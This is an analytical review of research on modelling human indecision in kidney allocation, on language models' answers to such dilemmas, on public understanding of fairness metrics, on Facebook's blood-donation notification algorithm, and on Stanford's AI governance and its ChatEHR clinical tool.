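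To test the models, the researchers ran a second study with 132 people who had the option to flip a coin and 132 who did not. Each person made 40 choices between randomly generated patients. The researchers excluded 26 people who had the option but never used it. They fitted each model to 20 of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other 20. For comparison, they included a small neural network, random guessing and a standard logit model, in which a patient with higher utility is more likely to be chosen. The table shows how many people each model fitted best.

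| Model | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced to choose (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both poor | 8 | 1 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random guessing | 1 | 6 |
| Dominance | 0 | 2 |

McElfresh and colleagues write in the main text that they ranked the models on the training answers, but the table's caption refers to the test answers. The counts support the caption, because the neural network fitted the training answers almost perfectly and would have come first for nearly everyone if the models had been ranked on those.

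No model was best for most people. The small-difference model, which is closest to the usual assumption about indecision, did well but fitted best for only about a quarter of those who could flip. Whichever model fitted them best, people generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents.

The models' advantage in prediction was small. For the typical person who could flip, the both-good model gave the person's actual answers an average probability of about 44%, compared with 41% for the standard logit and 33% for guessing. (These are geometric averages computed from the paper's median scores.) The neural network got 32%, worse than guessing, because it had learned the quirks of 20 answers. It did better at predicting a whole population from 100 people's answers, though it didn't explain why they flipped.

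The researchers were surprised that the large-difference model did so well, since few people would expect someone to flip a coin when one patient is clearly better. It did best in the forced group, where nobody could flip and the data held little information about when they would have wanted to. The models' setup may have helped, because the computer could give each patient feature a weight only between −1 and 1. Both difference models score A by *u*(A) − *u*(B) and B by the reverse, which counts the utility gap twice, so they can describe firmer preferences than a standard logit can within the same limits. The both-poor and both-good models lack this advantage and did no better than the standard logit on forced choices. The large-difference model's success in the forced group is therefore only weak evidence that people who must choose still follow a hidden rule about when to flip.

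The study is also limited because its patients were hypothetical and had only three features, and its participants were paid online workers in the United States. McElfresh and colleagues warn against using the results to guide transplant policy. Participants could express indecision only by choosing to flip a coin, but they might have done so because they couldn't decide, thought a lottery was fairest, or didn't want to be responsible for the outcome. The researchers raise all three possibilities, but none of the five models directly represents fairness or responsibility.

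### What people say about their choices

Members of the Duke group later interviewed 20 people from the US public, who talked through three choices between kidney patients (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum of features would not capture. One, for example, cared whether a patient had children but not whether they had one or two. The indecision models use such a weighted sum, so a second child counts as much as the first.

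The interviews may also help explain why the dominance model, which counts every feature, did so badly. People found a choice easy when every feature they cared about favoured the same patient, but they ignored features they considered irrelevant and often dismissed small differences. Some interviewees said they needed more information about the patients, a reason for indecision that none of the five models includes. Four people changed their minds about something during the interview. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common such reasoning is.

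In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers. They surveyed 404 people in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, repeating six questions in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other. Models trained on each person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. Participants had to choose a patient every time, so some of the changes could be indecision that a coin-flip option would have revealed. Others could be tiredness or a real change of view, and it isn't possible to distinguish these explanations from the answers alone.

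### Comparing people with language models

McElfresh's survey data have also been used to test AI. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put questions from the indecision research to language models from 2024 and 2025. Without the option to flip a coin, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while individual models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When they could flip a coin, the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar", "I need more information" or a statement that both or neither deserved the kidney made little difference.

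The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people who could flip a coin, and tested them on each person's remaining ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple neural network trained only on the survey. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips people made.

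Newer models sometimes do the opposite. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, some with and without extended reasoning, on cases adapted from another Duke study. Only one of the two patients had a history of drinking, smoking or drug use. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history, and most of the rest chose at random. Models with extended reasoning chose that patient 9% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Nearly all the models mostly chose at random, including when the option was worded as a coin flip.

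In a related set of questions, the models rated patients about as responsible for their habits as people did. But they rated allocating a kidney on that basis as much more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier results to the cases, in which the patients differed only in a habit that the models did not penalize. The models were also newer, so the cases may not fully explain the contrast.

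## Blood donation at Facebook and AI in Stanford's hospitals

In the Duke studies, members of the public said what a kidney algorithm should value. In his dissertation, McElfresh argues that people like them should also help design algorithms. His work on blood donation and hospital AI shows how far large organizations have involved such people in design.

### Stakeholders and technicians

McElfresh distinguishes stakeholders, who use an algorithm or feel its effects, from technicians, who build it. He argues that practical algorithms need close collaboration between the two, mainly because stakeholders live with the benefits and harms and so are best placed to judge whether a system behaves well, or whether anyone should use it at all. Mathematics can't settle those questions, because a more accurate algorithm may be harder to understand, and removing one bias can introduce another, so someone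 has to decide which matters more. Stakeholders also supply the data, expertise and access that applied research needs.

He criticizes his own field for neglecting them. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to show people why a model gave a particular answer, often call an explanation useful because it has certain mathematical properties. But asking people which explanations they like may not be enough either. In surveys for the dissertation, people rated four kinds of explanation, then used one of them to judge whether a model had a bug in each of ten examples. Their ratings mostly did not predict how well they did.

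McElfresh concedes that most technicians have no personal stake in what they build and that most stakeholders are not computer scientists. He also accepts that nobody can consult everyone. For example, the managers of an advertising platform can agree to an experiment, but the researchers can't ask every advertiser and customer. He suggests learning from shared decision-making in medicine, in which the doctor explains the treatments and their likely outcomes, and the patient explains what matters to them. He leaves the details of applying this to algorithms to future research.

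The dissertation has little on regulation. McElfresh wrote in 2021 that the law explicitly covered few uses of algorithms, and gave privacy laws and local bans on facial recognition as examples. He thought regulators were hesitant because AI's harms and benefits were hard to weigh and they did not want to stifle research. He proposed no new rules, but warned that cheap medical AI could become a low-quality substitute for doctors in places that already lack them.

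### Whether people understand fairness rules

Stakeholders need to understand fairness rules if they are to help choose one. Saha, Schumann and colleagues, including McElfresh as third of six authors, tested whether non-experts understand such rules in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020). They presented each rule as one that a hiring manager had to follow and did not mention algorithms, so that opinions about AI would not affect the answers.

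| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Women's share of job offers equals their share of applicants |
| Equal opportunity (false negatives) | Qualified men and qualified women are equally likely to be turned down |
| Equal opportunity (false positives) | Unqualified men and unqualified women are equally likely to get an offer |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error are equally common for men and women |

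Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for ten jobs. Demographic parity requires six offers to men and four to women, even if the ten best applicants are five men and five women. One question was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants, and the correct answer is no.

The first survey, in August 2019, tested only demographic parity. The 147 participants answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions correctly. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about four. More than a third of participants admitted relying at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule. They averaged just under five, compared with about seven for those who said they used only the rule.

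In early 2020, the researchers randomly assigned another 349 people to one of the four rules and added pictures to the explanations. This time, people's answers to the nine questions were not consistent enough to form a single reliable score, so the researchers dropped the questions that correlated poorly with the others, separately for each rule. The average score on the remaining questions was 53%.

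People did worst on the false-negative rule, scoring 11 percentage points lower than on demographic parity after accounting for education. That comparison is shaky, because the researchers kept only four questions for the false-negative rule and seven for demographic parity. The hiring example may also have contributed to the low scores. Several participants wrote that they didn't see why a manager would turn down qualified people.

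Education made a clearer difference. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. People's confidence in their understanding was related to their scores in the first survey but not in the second, so a designer can't rely on asking people whether they have understood.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. Saha and colleagues worry that the people who least understand AI bias may therefore be the least likely to protest. The correlation in the second survey was only about 0.11, so the education gap is the stronger reason for concern. Either way, a designer who asks the public to approve a fairness rule could get approval from people who have misunderstood it.

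### Matching blood donors with places to give

Facebook's Blood Donation tool lets people look for places to give blood and sign up for notifications about nearby hospitals, blood banks and blood drives. By December 2020, more than 85 million people had registered. In *Matching Algorithms for Blood Donation* (2021), McElfresh, Kroer and colleagues studied which place each person should be notified about. The team came from Maryland, Columbia University and Facebook.

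Facebook can't see whether someone goes on to give blood, so the team counted "meaningful actions", steps a person takes on Facebook after a notification, such as setting a reminder to donate or calling a blood bank. Only 3% to 4% of notifications led to such an action. To support the measure, the team cites a 2018 Facebook study in India and Brazil in which 20% of donors said Facebook had influenced their decision. This suggests that the tool can influence donors, but it doesn't show how many reminders or calls end in a donation.

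The team trained a boosted-tree model on past notifications to predict how likely a person was to act on a notification. The best predictor was whether the person had recently taken such an action, followed by age, city, number of Facebook friends and distance. People were 20% more likely to act if the place was less than 3 km away, and 12% more likely if they had not received a notification in the past 60 days. The model was only moderately accurate, ranking a notification that led to action above one that did not about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

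The simplest policy based on this model is to tell each person about the place they are most likely to act on. The team compared it with choosing a nearby place at random, which was similar to what Facebook already did. In simulations of 12 cities, the new policy increased expected donations by 5% to 10%, but the simulations assumed the model's predictions were right.

The real test ran from 23 November to 17 December 2019. The team randomly assigned users to one of the two policies, both of which sent each person one notification every 14 days. The table shows how many notifications led to a meaningful action.

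| Places near the user | Random choice | Most likely place |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,534 of 215,544 (4.9%) | 10,755 of 214,841 (5.0%) |
| Two or more | 15,551 of 420,230 (3.7%) | 16,054 of 412,387 (3.9%) |

The policy can only affect users with two or more places to donate nearby, because everyone else hears about the same place either way. Among users with two or more, the action rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, a relative increase of about 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase, calculated from the counts, is roughly 3% to 7.5%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

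The two policies treated users with one place nearby identically, yet these users' action rate was 2.4% higher in the group assigned to the new policy. That gap could be chance (p ≈ 0.07). If it reflects a real difference between the groups, the policy's own effect would be closer to 3% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

In the abstract of his dissertation, McElfresh describes the result as a 5% increase in the expected donation rate, but the test measured actions on Facebook, not donations. He also estimates that the policy could lead about 160,000 more people to act if the result held for all 85 million registered users. About a third of the notifications in the test went to people with only one place nearby, whom the policy can't help. Leaving out a third of users reduces the estimate to about 108,000, close to the figure of around 100,000 in McElfresh and colleagues'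 paper.

### Fairness to hospitals and blood banks

A policy that always picks the most likely place may never send anyone to a remote hospital. In the simulations, it never picked some places in 10 or 11 of the 12 cities (the dissertation gives both figures). This could be unfair to those places and their patients, and hospitals that get nothing from the tool might stop using it.

To measure fairness, the team compared *Y*, the number of actions a place can expect under a policy, with *m*, the number it can expect under random notification. A policy is γ-proportional if the lowest ratio *Y*/*m* is at least γ times the highest. Suppose random notification would produce 100 actions for a city hospital and 10 for a rural one. If a new policy produces 120 and 6, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.6, so γ is 0.5, and if the rural hospital gets nothing, γ is 0.

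One compromise is to choose a place at random with probability γ and otherwise choose the one whose notification the donor is most likely to act on. Every place can then expect at least γ times what it would get under random notification, and the total is at least 1 − γ times the maximum. The team's claim that this policy is also γ-proportional on average seems to be wrong. If γ = 0.5 and a donor is very slightly more likely to act on a notification about hospital A than one about hospital B, the donor hears about A 75% of the time and B 25%, while random notification would give each 50%. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the policy is only one-third proportional.

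A more elaborate policy also plans ahead for blood drives that might take place. In the simulations, adjusting γ moved this policy smoothly between favouring the total and favouring fairness. In three cities, it was almost as fair as random notification and produced more expected actions. Fairness did not reduce the total much, since random notification always achieved at least 90% of the maximum.

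The test on Facebook included neither compromise and covered only places that are always open to donors, such as hospitals and large blood banks. Because of its design, the team could not measure how the new policy affected individual places. McElfresh calls the test a proof of concept and says those effects would need closer study before the policy is used more widely.

### Governing AI in Stanford's hospitals

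McElfresh joined Stanford Health Care while it was building its own process for deciding which AI systems to use. It established this process, which it calls the Responsible AI Lifecycle, in 2023. According to Shah and colleagues, staff first sort a proposed system by risk and then assess it under FURM, a framework for fair, useful and reliable models that Callahan and colleagues published in 2024. Once a system is in use, staff monitor whether it runs without errors, still gives accurate answers and brings the intended benefit.

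Testing a model's accuracy may not show how much it benefits patients. One Stanford program uses a language model to look for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions they gave feedback on, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred to inpatient hospice care.

Some systems also go through an ethics assessment, which collects stakeholders' views on the benefits, risks and burdens, fairness between groups of patients, and whether to tell patients about the AI. This is close to the collaboration McElfresh called for in his dissertation, although the process is the work of the whole organization.

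### How ChatEHR works

Stanford launched SecureGPT, a secure chat website, in January 2024. It could not open patient records, so clinicians had to copy and paste the relevant text, which made it impractical for long histories. ChatEHR, the software for asking questions about a patient's record, came later.

The team then needed a way to give a model up-to-date records. According to Stanford HAI, the team first tried a database that updated only once a night, which was too slow for clinical decisions. Adding live messages from other hospital systems made the data too complicated to maintain. The team eventually chose Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard format for exchanging medical data.

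The October 2025 article divides the platform into four parts:

- The *model router* sends each question to a suitable language model through one secure gateway, which also keeps a log.
- The *data service* retrieves the patient's current information in FHIR format and organizes it.
- The *function server* runs the specific tasks, such as answering a question in a chat.
- The *integration service* connects the platform to the hospital's record software and handles logins and scheduled jobs.

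A clinician opens ChatEHR inside the patient's record and chooses a date range and types of data, such as notes or lab results. The integration service passes on the clinician's login and the patient's identity. When the clinician asks a question, the function server gets the data from the data service and sends it through the router to a model. If the record is too long for the model to process at once, the platform splits it and processes the parts in parallel, which lets it handle records of up to 20 million tokens (word fragments).

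The article mentions response times of under a second, even for extensive histories. Later usage data show longer times, with most answers taking less than 20 seconds but some taking up to 50. For complex patients, the platform spent nearly all of the response time assembling the record.

### What the first months of ChatEHR showed

A pilot of ChatEHR began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to about 150. The team interviewed 15 clinicians and administrative staff, surveyed a group of nurses and added features that testers requested, such as the ability to choose dates and data sources. Nearly all the consultation that Shah and colleagues describe was with staff, although errors in a summary could also affect patients. In September 2025, Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians, who first had to watch a training video.

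McElfresh is the 18th of 57 authors on the paper that reports these results. The paper reports 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in the first three months. It describes all 1,075 as routine users, but only 729 had used the chat in more than one week, and about 100 used it on a typical day. The 23,000 "sessions" seem to be individual questions, because the team's analysis of the logs up to 1 December found 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers.

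Summaries were the most common request. To estimate how often they were wrong, the team analysed 719 summaries from a 10% sample of conversations. Software broke each summary into short passages and searched the patient's record for up to 200 similar passages. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the record supported the summary. The team counted a claim as a hallucination if it had no support in the retrieved passages, and as an inaccuracy if it contradicted them.

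| Errors per summary | Pilot (447 summaries) | After launch (719 summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Total | 2.49 | 2.33 |

Half of the summaries after launch had at most one error, so a smaller number of bad ones raised the average. A manual review during the pilot found that the mistakes were mostly about the order of events, numbers such as lab results, who had done what, and the overall care plan. These mistakes can matter a great deal in medicine, but a wrong date and a wrong diagnosis count the same in an average.

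The estimates could be too high or too low. If the search missed the passage that supported a claim, the checking model could count a true statement as a hallucination. It could also overlook real errors. The training video told clinicians to verify answers before relying on them, but Shah and colleagues warn that people may check less as they get used to the tool. The team planned to link each fact to its place in the record to make checking easier.

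The financial benefits are less certain than the usage figures. The team estimates total savings of $6 million in the first year, including about $2.2 million from the chat. The chat estimate assumes that 100 people each ask three questions a day, that each answer saves ten minutes, and that their time is worth $120 an hour. The team did not measure the ten minutes, and the time clinicians spend checking answers would reduce the savings. The team notes that the minutes saved often come in fragments too short to use for other work.
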